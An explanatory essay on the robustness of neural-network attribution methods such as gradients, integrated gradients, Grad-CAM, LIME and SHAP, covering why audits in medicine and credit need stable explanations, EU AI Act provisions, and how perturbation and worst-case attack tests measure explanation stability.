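# Why explanations of neural networks must be robust in safety-critical uses, and how their robustness is tested

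## What attributions are and what it means for one to be robust

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "malignant" for a pathology slide. The label depends on a very large number of learned weights, and a doctor cannot learn why a particular slide received its label by reading them. Explainable AI develops methods for answering such questions. One of its most common tools is the attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature of the input counted towards the model's output. A feature can be a pixel, a word in a document or a column in a table of loan applicants. For images, software usually draws the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map.

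An attribution is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Papers also call this property attributional robustness, stability, consistency or low sensitivity. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases where a user would expect it: the explanation for a predicted credit card failure, and the heatmap for a COVID risk prediction from a chest X-ray. A change that no person can see should not alter either explanation much.

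### Class scores and gradients

A classifier computes a class score for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score. A last step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Attribution methods often use the score before softmax, written here as $f(x)$ for an input $x$ and one chosen class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, whereas the raw score concerns that class alone.

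If the model were linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the weights $w$ would serve as an explanation, since a pixel with a large weight has a large effect on the score. Deep networks are far from linear, but near any single input, a linear function approximates the network. The weights of that function are the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the score changes as feature $i$ changes and the other features stay fixed. If the gradient at some pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list.

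### Four kinds of attribution method

The simple gradient method uses this list directly. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of each derivative, ignoring its sign, and for a colour image keep the largest of the three values at each pixel. The brightest pixels on the resulting map are those where a small change would affect the score most. The map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the simple gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input that could have changed the output.

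Integrated gradients, the method they propose instead, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, often a black picture). It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example with baseline 0, half of the line from 0 to 2 has gradient 1 and the other half has gradient 0. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which is the full change in output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The choice of baseline matters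 a good deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2 from a baseline of (0, 0), but the second feature gets everything from (1, 0), and both answers are correct relative to their baselines.

Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy, and Grad-CAM avoids this by working deeper in the network. A convolutional network, the usual architecture for images when the method appeared, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and average the gradient of the class score over each map to get its weight $w_k$. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

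$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM drops negative values because those locations probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the heatmap sometimes covers more than the desired object. For the networks studied in the Grad-CAM paper, the heatmap has only 14 × 14 cells, so software enlarges it to fit the picture. At that resolution, it can show where a cat is but not which of its stripes mattered.

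The remaining methods need no gradients. They alter the input many times, record the model's outputs, and summarise the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random words from a text or greys out random patches of an image, and then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs of the classifier $f$. The fit minimises $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$, where the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for altered inputs $z$ that are closer to the original, and a cap on the number of features keeps the explanation short. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

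SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the features to the model one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

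Here $d$ is the number of features and $v(T)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in the set $T$ have known values. Exact calculation uses all $2^d$ such sets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. General-purpose versions such as Kernel SHAP therefore use a random sample of the sets.

### Perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an input, and any claim about it depends on how one measures its size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance.

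Digital colour images usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Under an L-infinity limit of 8, each number may change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 stays between 120 and 136. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this limit and describe the resulting images as "perceptively indistinguishable" from the originals. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the same limit is written as 8/255, as in some experiments by Kamath and colleagues.

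The L2 norm ranks changes differently. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 gives an L2 size of roughly 3,100. Changing one number from 0 to 255 gives an L2 size of only 255, though it can leave a visible speck. Ghorbani and colleagues chose L-infinity because it tightly limits how much each feature can change.

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation chosen to make the model predict the wrong label. Researchers first demonstrated such inputs for neural networks in 2013. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on perturbed inputs chosen to make it err. The goal is prediction robustness, which means that no perturbation within the limit changes the predicted label.

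### Explanation robustness

Explanation robustness concerns the attribution over the same set of perturbations. Ghorbani and colleagues state the problem as a search for the worst case. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the attribution at $x$, $\epsilon$ for the limit and $D$ for some measure of how far apart two attributions are, the quantity of interest is

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

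If this maximum is small, no permitted perturbation can change the explanation much. If it is large, at least one can, and a perturbation found by searching for such a change is an explanation attack. The label must stay the same because an explanation ought to change when the decision does.

For example, suppose a lender's model scores an applicant by the larger of two features, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and approves anyone above 0.3. An applicant at (0.51, 0.50) scores 0.51, and the gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the score entirely to the first feature. If the first feature falls by 0.02, the score drops only to 0.50 and the applicant is still approved, but the gradient becomes (0, 1), which attributes the score entirely to the second feature. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also shift completely, from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.50). Shapley values from the same baseline barely change,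 from (0.26, 0.25) to (0.245, 0.255), although the top-ranked feature does switch. Robustness is therefore a property of the model and the attribution method together, and the measured size of a change depends on the choice of $D$.

Other papers vary the definition. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a given radius of the input, without an explicit condition on the label. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) includes a similar condition, counting only neighbours with the same model output. A related measure, local stability, divides the change in the explanation by the size of the perturbation region.

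*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the maximum with an average over small, non-adversarial changes such as sensor noise. The average describes ordinary operation, but it can look good even when one rare perturbation ruins the explanation, so someone worried about deliberate manipulation needs the maximum. Neither figure measures whether an explanation is correct, because a method that returned the same scores for every input would get a perfect result on both.

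### Other reasons an explanation can change

Explanations also vary when nobody has touched the input, and a test of explanation robustness has to keep these sources of variation out.

Retraining a model can change its attributions. Two training runs with different random starting points can produce equally accurate models that base the same decision on different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. A changed attribution may then accurately reflect a changed model, though the same paper warns that different attributions do not prove that the two models work differently inside.

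Different attribution methods can give different results for the same model and input. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley approach splits it evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work out this example, think it somewhat subjective to prefer either result. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

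Methods that sample at random can give different explanations for the same input each time they are run. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on single data points and recorded the top three features each time. On synthetic data, the features differed between runs. But on one newsgroup post the top three words were the same in every run, and on criminal-risk records the selection barely varied over 50 runs. The noise therefore varies by case, and anyone testing LIME or sampled SHAP should first run the method repeatedly on the unchanged input. Otherwise they will mistake sampling noise for fragility.

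### The test in three steps

With the model and the attribution method held fixed, most robustness tests follow the same procedure:

1. Choose nearby inputs. The tester picks a norm and a limit, generates perturbed copies of the input either at random or by a search for damaging ones, and discards any copy whose predicted label has changed.
2. Compute attributions. The tester runs the same method with the same settings on the original and on each copy, always for the same class.
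3. Compare them. A distance, an overlap or a rank correlation turns each pair of attributions into a number, and the tester reports the worst value or the average.

*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, measures robustness using 10 random perturbations with every entry between −0.02 and 0.02. It rescales each attribution to unit length so that only its pattern counts, divides the distance between the original and perturbed attributions by the size of the perturbation, and reports the largest result. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, also estimates its maximum from random draws. Ten draws cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so the true maximum may be much higher than the largest value in the sample. *FRInGe* therefore presents its figure as an approximation, not a worst-case bound.

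## Why safety audits need stable explanations

Robustness tests are worth the effort when people base decisions on attributions, as auditors do when they judge whether a model uses the right evidence. Accuracy figures don't show this, because a model can reach the right label for a bad reason. John Zech's post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows heatmaps from a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network sometimes picked up signs of the disease, but it often gave large weight to the word PORTABLE printed in a corner and to the markers for the patient's left side, which differ between scanners. Hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so the word helps to predict pneumonia without being a sign of it. Applied Radiology reports in *Approach to Demystifying Black Box AI Needs More Work* that clinical practices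 already use saliency maps to check the quality of AI readings of chest X-rays.

### The argument in steps

The case for stable explanations runs as follows:

1. The auditor examines the attributions for some cases and concludes that the model uses the right evidence, such as tumour tissue.
2. This verdict has to hold for similar cases that the auditor has not seen, because the point of the audit is to decide whether doctors can use the model on new patients.
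3. It can hold for those cases only if inputs that are alike in every way that matters get similar attributions.
4. Suppose that an indistinguishable copy of an examined slide gets the same prediction and a very different attribution. The auditor could just as well have received the copy, and would then have reached a different verdict. The map of the original therefore does not justify the verdict.

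The verdict may still be correct, but the auditor lacks the evidence for it.

How much the fragility of explanation maps matters depends on how the auditor uses them. If an auditor draws 500 slides at random from a hospital's archive and the maps score tumour tissue highest in 490 of them, that is decent evidence about future slides from the same hospital. This holds even if a search could find, for each of the 500 slides, a perturbation that ruins its map, because ordinary slides are very unlikely to contain such perturbations. Fragility matters much more when someone relies on the map of one particular case or has a reason to search for such a perturbation.

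### A biopsy and a loan

In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, a model labels a pathology image as malignant, and a saliency map highlights one section of it. The doctor investigates that section, perhaps looks for similar features in other patients, and may use this one map to decide where to take a biopsy. But a second image that looks the same, and that the model also correctly labels as malignant, could get a map that highlights a different section. Because both labels are correct, the doctor can't tell from them that a map is wrong. A doctor who follows the wrong map may biopsy healthy tissue, and the patient then needs a second procedure or is falsely reassured.

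The doctor would need more than a stable map to use it safely in this way. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* points out that an attribution identifies what contributed to the model's output, which is different from what caused the disease or what would treat it effectively.

The second case is a credit refusal. Suppose a lender rates income and savings from 0 to 1 and scores each applicant by the lower rating, whereas the lender in the earlier example used the larger of two features. This lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.6. An applicant with 0.50 for income and 0.51 for savings scores 0.50, and a gradient explanation names income as the only reason. If one more payslip had raised the income rating to 0.52, the score would have been 0.51. The lender would still have refused the loan, but the explanation would have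 named only savings.

An applicant who acts on the first explanation and raises the income rating to 0.70 scores 0.51 and is refused again. The first explanation also makes the decision harder to contest. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* describes the rationale behind a decision as key to challenging it. If the lender has recorded the savings wrongly, the first explanation gives the applicant no reason to check them.

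### Three sources of trouble

#### Measurement noise

Scanners, image compression and late paperwork all change inputs slightly without anyone intending harm. Ghorbani and colleagues tested random changes by shifting every pixel value up or down by 8 steps out of 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the maps did not change much. Kamath and colleagues argue that metrics that compare maps pixel by pixel create "a false sense of fragility", because they penalise a shift of one or two pixels. A doctor would not move a biopsy needle for such a shift. For images, then, the main practical burden of noise is probably the extra work of checking for it, by computing the map again on a second scan or on a few noisy copies.

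Input errors can do more damage in tables of personal data, and one documented case involves predictions rather than explanations. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, requires more than 130 factors. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that typing errors seem to be common in these calculations and have sometimes determined the outcome of bail decisions. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of error, about 73% of the surveys would contain at least one error. Any attribution computed from such a survey would use the same wrong inputs as the score.

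#### An outsider who alters the input

An attacker could change an image so that the map highlights the wrong place, and in the pathology example would in effect choose the site of the biopsy. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that such attacks are possible on benchmark photographs and warned that they might be especially hard to detect because the label stays the same.

The attacker needs access to the image at some point between the scanner and the model, and the most effective attacks also use the model's gradients. The motive is less obvious, since a person with that much access could often do more harm by changing the diagnosis itself. Ghorbani and colleagues present the biopsy as a possible security concern and do not report an incident. A hospital can protect itself fairly cheaply against tampering after the scan, for example by storing a checksum of each image at the scanner and comparing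 it before anyone looks at the map. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that an altered figure in a table may be easier to notice than altered pixels.

#### A model owner who wants to pass the audit

The owner of a model has the clearest motive to manipulate its explanations and already has the access needed to do so. Goethals and colleagues list several ways the provider of an explanation can manipulate it without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to a different explanation method or change the method's settings. If the method uses random sampling, the provider can run it repeatedly until it produces a convenient result. The explanations produced in these ways can all be technically correct.

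Counterfactual explanations, for example, list changes to the input that would have reversed the decision. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, one algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed every feature, including sex. A bank that favours one demographic group could therefore tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning the group. Some software makes this very easy by letting the provider specify which features may appear in an explanation.

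Owners can select stability results in the same way. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks that all classified chest X-rays very well. They tested stability under retraining rather than under perturbed inputs, measuring how much the highlighted area for each image overlapped before and after fine-tuning, a last round of training. Identical areas score 1. With an attribution method called LayerCAM, the network InceptionV3 scored 0.777 and DenseNet201 scored 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the order reversed, with InceptionV3 at 0.643 and DenseNet201 at 0.690. A company selling InceptionV3 could report only the LayerCAM results.

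People whom the model treats unfairly lose the chance to contest its decisions, and the regulator approves a model that should have failed. Goethals and colleagues give hypothetical examples, but they cite experiments in which researchers carried out such manipulations, sometimes by altering the model itself. The usual robustness test, which changes the input, offers little protection against a dishonest owner who changes the explanation method instead. To guard against this, an auditor has to choose the method, its settings and the test cases before the owner sees any results.

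### Objections and replies

#### An unstable map may be accurate

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves point out that if the network's sensitivity really differs between the original and the perturbed copy, both gradient maps are correct and the fragility is in the network. In the loan example, both explanations are correct because income holds the score down at (0.50, 0.51) and savings hold it down at (0.52, 0.51).

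The auditor's difficulty remains, because a correct explanation for one input may not apply to similar inputs. But if unstable maps reflect a fragile network, the audit should report that fragility. A developer who smoothed the maps without changing the network would only hide it. An auditor should also check for the instability with more than one attribution method before concluding that the network is fragile, because in Elangovan and Ting's comparison, how much a network's maps appeared to change depended on the method.

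#### Medicine may need validation more than explanations

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports an objection from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who think explanations can help users understand a model in general but not judge its output for an individual patient. In their view, users often cannot tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible, and they fall back on unsupported intuition. If they are right, it hardly matters whether an explanation for one patient is stable, because no doctor should act on it.

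Other critics add that medical tools should be assessed through randomised trials and similar evidence, since doctors already use drugs that work for unknown reasons. *To explain or not to explain?* also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make it harder for users to recognise a wrong prediction. The history of pneumonia models gives some support to the case for testing. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 model that performed very well at first but much worse on external validation, meaning a test on data from elsewhere. This test exposed the failure without requiring anyone to trust a heatmap. The model had learned to recognise an X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk.

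Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can use both explanations and thorough evaluation. They think such evaluation should be the default, but explanations can first help developers discard clinically implausible models without the expense of a trial. Trials also have weaknesses, such as enrolling patients who do not represent those seen in practice. Cinà and colleagues also think the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has recognised it as a kidney. But "glucose" in a health record means the same thing to a doctor as it does in the data, so the doctor can consider whether a high score for it makes sense.

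The pathology map explains an image from a single patient, the kind of case in which Cinà and colleagues accept that the risk is real. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes researchers who tested such heatmaps and similarly found them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The loan model's features, by contrast, have plain meanings. Validation cannot replace the explanation there, because a model that is accurate on average can still refuse one applicant because of a wrongly recorded figure. The argument for stable explanations of individual decisions is therefore stronger in credit than in pathology, although most of the perturbation research uses images.

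#### An interpretable model may be the better choice

Rudin rejects explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in one case in ten, users cannot tell which one, so they cannot trust it in any case. This argument applies better to LIME, which builds a separate simple model, than to gradients, which are exact derivatives of the original model. Rudin also objects that saliency maps do not show what the network does with the highlighted area. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look nearly identical.

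She proposes using a model simple enough for people to read instead. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

The COMPAS dispute also shows how an audit that relies on an explanation can go wrong. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that this conclusion was unjustified because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS might use only those. A linear model has the same weights for every defendant, so the explanation was perfectly stable and a robustness test would have found nothing wrong.

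Interpretable models reduce instability in explanations but do not eliminate it. Even a short list of rules can give two similar people different reasons if a threshold falls between them. However, the auditor can read that threshold in the rule instead of having to search for it.

Two replies point to limits in Rudin's proposal. *No silver bullet* argues that users cannot get good explanations just by inspecting a model, even a simple one, because the reasons a person reads off a decision tree may include many unnecessary features. Software has to compute the shorter, correct ones. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models cannot adequately capture many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. An interpretable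 model is often the obvious first choice for a lender, and Cinà and colleagues also recommend simple models wherever possible. The case for interpretable models is harder to make for pathology images, which consist of raw pixels, although Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has two provisions that directly concern explanations, but neither requires explanations to be stable.

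*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them (deployers) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions for use that describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques as one way to meet these requirements.

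Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15 against which the provider has tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A provider whose product displays heatmaps would have some reason to include them in the robustness tests, but Article 13 does not explicitly require this. A bank or hospital could therefore receive complete instructions and still not know whether the heatmaps remain stable when the input changes slightly.

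*Article 86* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. It covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of uses that includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the loan example, an applicant could argue that a reason which changes with one payslip is not meaningful, but the text leaves that question open.

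Most of these rules do not apply yet. According to the text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so applicants may not be able to make much use of the right before then.

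Aircraft and machinery come mainly under the laws for their own sectors. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must carry the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 13, over into the machinery regulation. For aircraft, the rules on explanations are a matter for aviation law and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which issues its own guidance on machine learning.

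The EU could still introduce a stability requirement through technical standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, cites the late preparation of these standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Once the Official Journal publishes a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the matching obligations (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A standard on transparency or robustness could specify which perturbations to test and how much an explanation may change. Elangovan and Ting's request to medical regulators is more modest. They want every submission to name the attribution method behind its stability claims.

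## How the nearby inputs are chosen

The choice of nearby inputs can decide the result of a robustness test. The lender in the earlier example scores applicants by the larger of two features, and the gradient explanation for the applicant at (0.51, 0.50) names only the first feature. A tester who adds random noise of up to 0.02 to each feature will see the explanation switch to the second feature in about 28% of the copies. A tester who searches for the worst case will find a switch immediately. A third tester, who moves the applicant 5% of the way towards a typical customer at (0.70, 0.50), gets (0.5195, 0.50) and sees no change. All three tests use the same model and attribution method, and their perturbations are of similar size.

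### Random noise

Adding random noise takes the least computation. The tester adds a small random number to every feature, drawing it from either a uniform distribution, where all values between two limits are equally likely, or a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

If 1% of all noisy copies get a very different map, ten draws have only about a 10% chance of including one, and the tester needs about 300 draws for a 95% chance. A tester who draws 300 copies and finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1%. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan and Ji, 2022) also treats noise statistically. Its method, MeTFA, computes a confidence interval for each feature's score and tests whether the feature is significantly important.

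Such statements hold only for the noise that the tester used, and independent noise on thousands of features produces perturbations in only a narrow range of sizes. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number changes by a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05, the L2 size of the perturbation is almost always between 1.56 and 1.64. Smaller and larger perturbations almost never occur, although many of them also change each number by at most 0.05.

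Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, observed this clustering and also found that their network misclassified many noisy copies of an example image. It misclassified about half of the copies with noise within ±0.05, and 85% with noise within ±0.06. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. A tester has to discard the misclassified copies, and the rest are no longer a random sample because they tend to lie on the side away from the class boundary. Rates this high suggest that the image was close to a boundary or that the network was unusually sensitive, so other images may lose far fewer copies.

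### Searching for the worst case

The method of Ghorbani and colleagues, which they posted in 2017 and published in 2019, is the historical starting point for worst-case tests. No formula gives the largest change in the map that the limit and the label constraint allow, so their algorithm approaches it in small steps:

$$x^{p} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{p-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x, x^{p-1})\big)\Big)$$

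Here $D$ measures how far the map of the current image $x^{p-1}$ has moved from the map of the original $x$, and the gradient is taken with respect to the current image. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by $\alpha$. Clipping brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 steps of 0.5. With a limit of 8, a pixel can reach the limit in 16 steps, and the other steps correct which pixels go up and which go down. The steps do not use the label. At the end, the algorithm returns whichever of the 300 images has the largest $D$ among those that kept the original label.

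Top-k overlap, the share of the highest-scored pixels that stay among the highest, would be an obvious choice for $D$. But it changes in jumps as pixels enter or leave the top group, so it has no useful gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map so that its scores add up to 1 and use three smoother measures:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
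- The centre-of-mass attack computes the average position of the scores, weighted by their size, and moves it as far as possible. They chose it because this centre often captures the user's attention.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker has picked. In one example, the network still correctly recognises a trailer truck, but the map highlights a cloud above it.

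#### Why the search needs a smooth stand-in for ReLU

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. A network of such units is made of many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient. The lender's model has the same structure, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Its gradient is (1, 0) wherever the first feature is larger. At (0.51, 0.50), a tiny step in any direction doesn't change the gradient, so testing only tiny steps would not reveal that the explanation can switch after a slightly longer one.

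Ghorbani and colleagues solved this by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, when computing the steps. One version of softplus is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which matches ReLU more closely as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 10$, the lender's gradient at (0.51, 0.50) becomes roughly (0.52, 0.48), and its first number falls steadily as the first feature falls, so the search has a direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the resulting images on the original ReLU network, where they were also effective.

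#### The experiments

They attacked 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images, using SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network. They tested simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. With a limit of 8, random noise left the overlap among the top 1,000 pixels below 30%. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks reduced the overlap much further than noise did, and also the rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orderings of the pixels agree. The two attacks did about equally well on these measures, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the appearance of the maps more. None of the attacks changed the label, and the network's confidence barely changed.

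Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. CIFAR-10 images were also harder to attack than ImageNet images, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to CIFAR-10 images having far fewer pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying influential training examples instead of pixels. These functions estimate how the error on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. The researchers trained the last layer of a network on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. They then altered 200 test images, each in a single step meant to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. When no pixel could change by more than 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

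That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the attack targeted three of the five. More telling, the influences of all the training images after the attack were essentially uncorrelated with those before it, whereas random noise of a similar size lowered the correlation only to about 0.8. In one case, the network's confidence in classifying an image as a sunflower increased, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

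The effect also occurs in newer and larger networks than SqueezeNet. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted attacks on the explanation maps of models based on CLIP, which match pictures with text. The perturbations were imperceptible and left the predictions unchanged, and the attacker needed only partial knowledge of the model.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

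When a search finds a nearby image with a very different map, it shows that the explanation for the original image is not robust, and anyone can check this by running the model on the perturbed copy and comparing the maps. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because it tests very few of the permitted images. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each may change by up to 8 in either direction, most can take 17 different values. The number of permitted images therefore has about 185,000 digits, and a search of 300 steps tests only 300 of those images. The largest change it finds in the map is only a lower bound on the largest change that exists.

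Poor settings can also make a search fail. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, attacked a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied only the softplus setting $\beta$. They kept the original network for computing the maps and used softplus only to estimate how the gradient changes:

$$\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

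This expression is close to zero everywhere if $\beta$ is very small, and everywhere except very near $z = 0$ if $\beta$ is very large. In both cases it no longer guides the search. The measured top-k overlap changed considerably with $\beta$, and at extreme settings the search could not find good perturbations. The network was the same throughout, so a tester who had tried only an extreme setting would have reported fragile explanations as stable.

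Comparisons between attribution methods have the same weakness. Integrated gradients may have resisted the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues because its maps are more stable, or because the same 300 steps work less well on an average of 100 gradients. A model owner can also get a good robustness result by using a weak search. An auditor should therefore ask how many steps and restarts the search used (the evaluations in *FAR* used 7 steps and 3 restarts) and what smoothing it applied. The auditor should also run at least one different search, although only a mathematical proof can cover every permitted perturbation.

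### Realistic variation

Most hospitals and banks will encounter ordinary variation in their data much more often than an attack. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robustness to changes expected in normal data from robustness to malicious changes. To test the first kind, one can imitate changes that occur in use, such as a patient lying at a slightly different angle or a sensor adding grain to the picture. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* cites Kindermans and colleagues (2019), who found that even simple transformations of the input can alter saliency maps.

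The usual norms measure these changes poorly. Rotating a 224 × 224 image by 5 degrees moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 10 positions. Where a dark outline crosses a bright background, individual pixel values can change by almost the full range of 255, far more than a limit of 8 allows, yet a doctor would see the same scan at a slight angle.

When the tester rotates the picture, a perfect explanation would rotate with it, so the tester has to turn the second map back before comparing it with the first. Otherwise a heatmap that followed a tumour exactly could lose much of its overlap with the first map. A coarse 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map would hide part of this error, because each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels.

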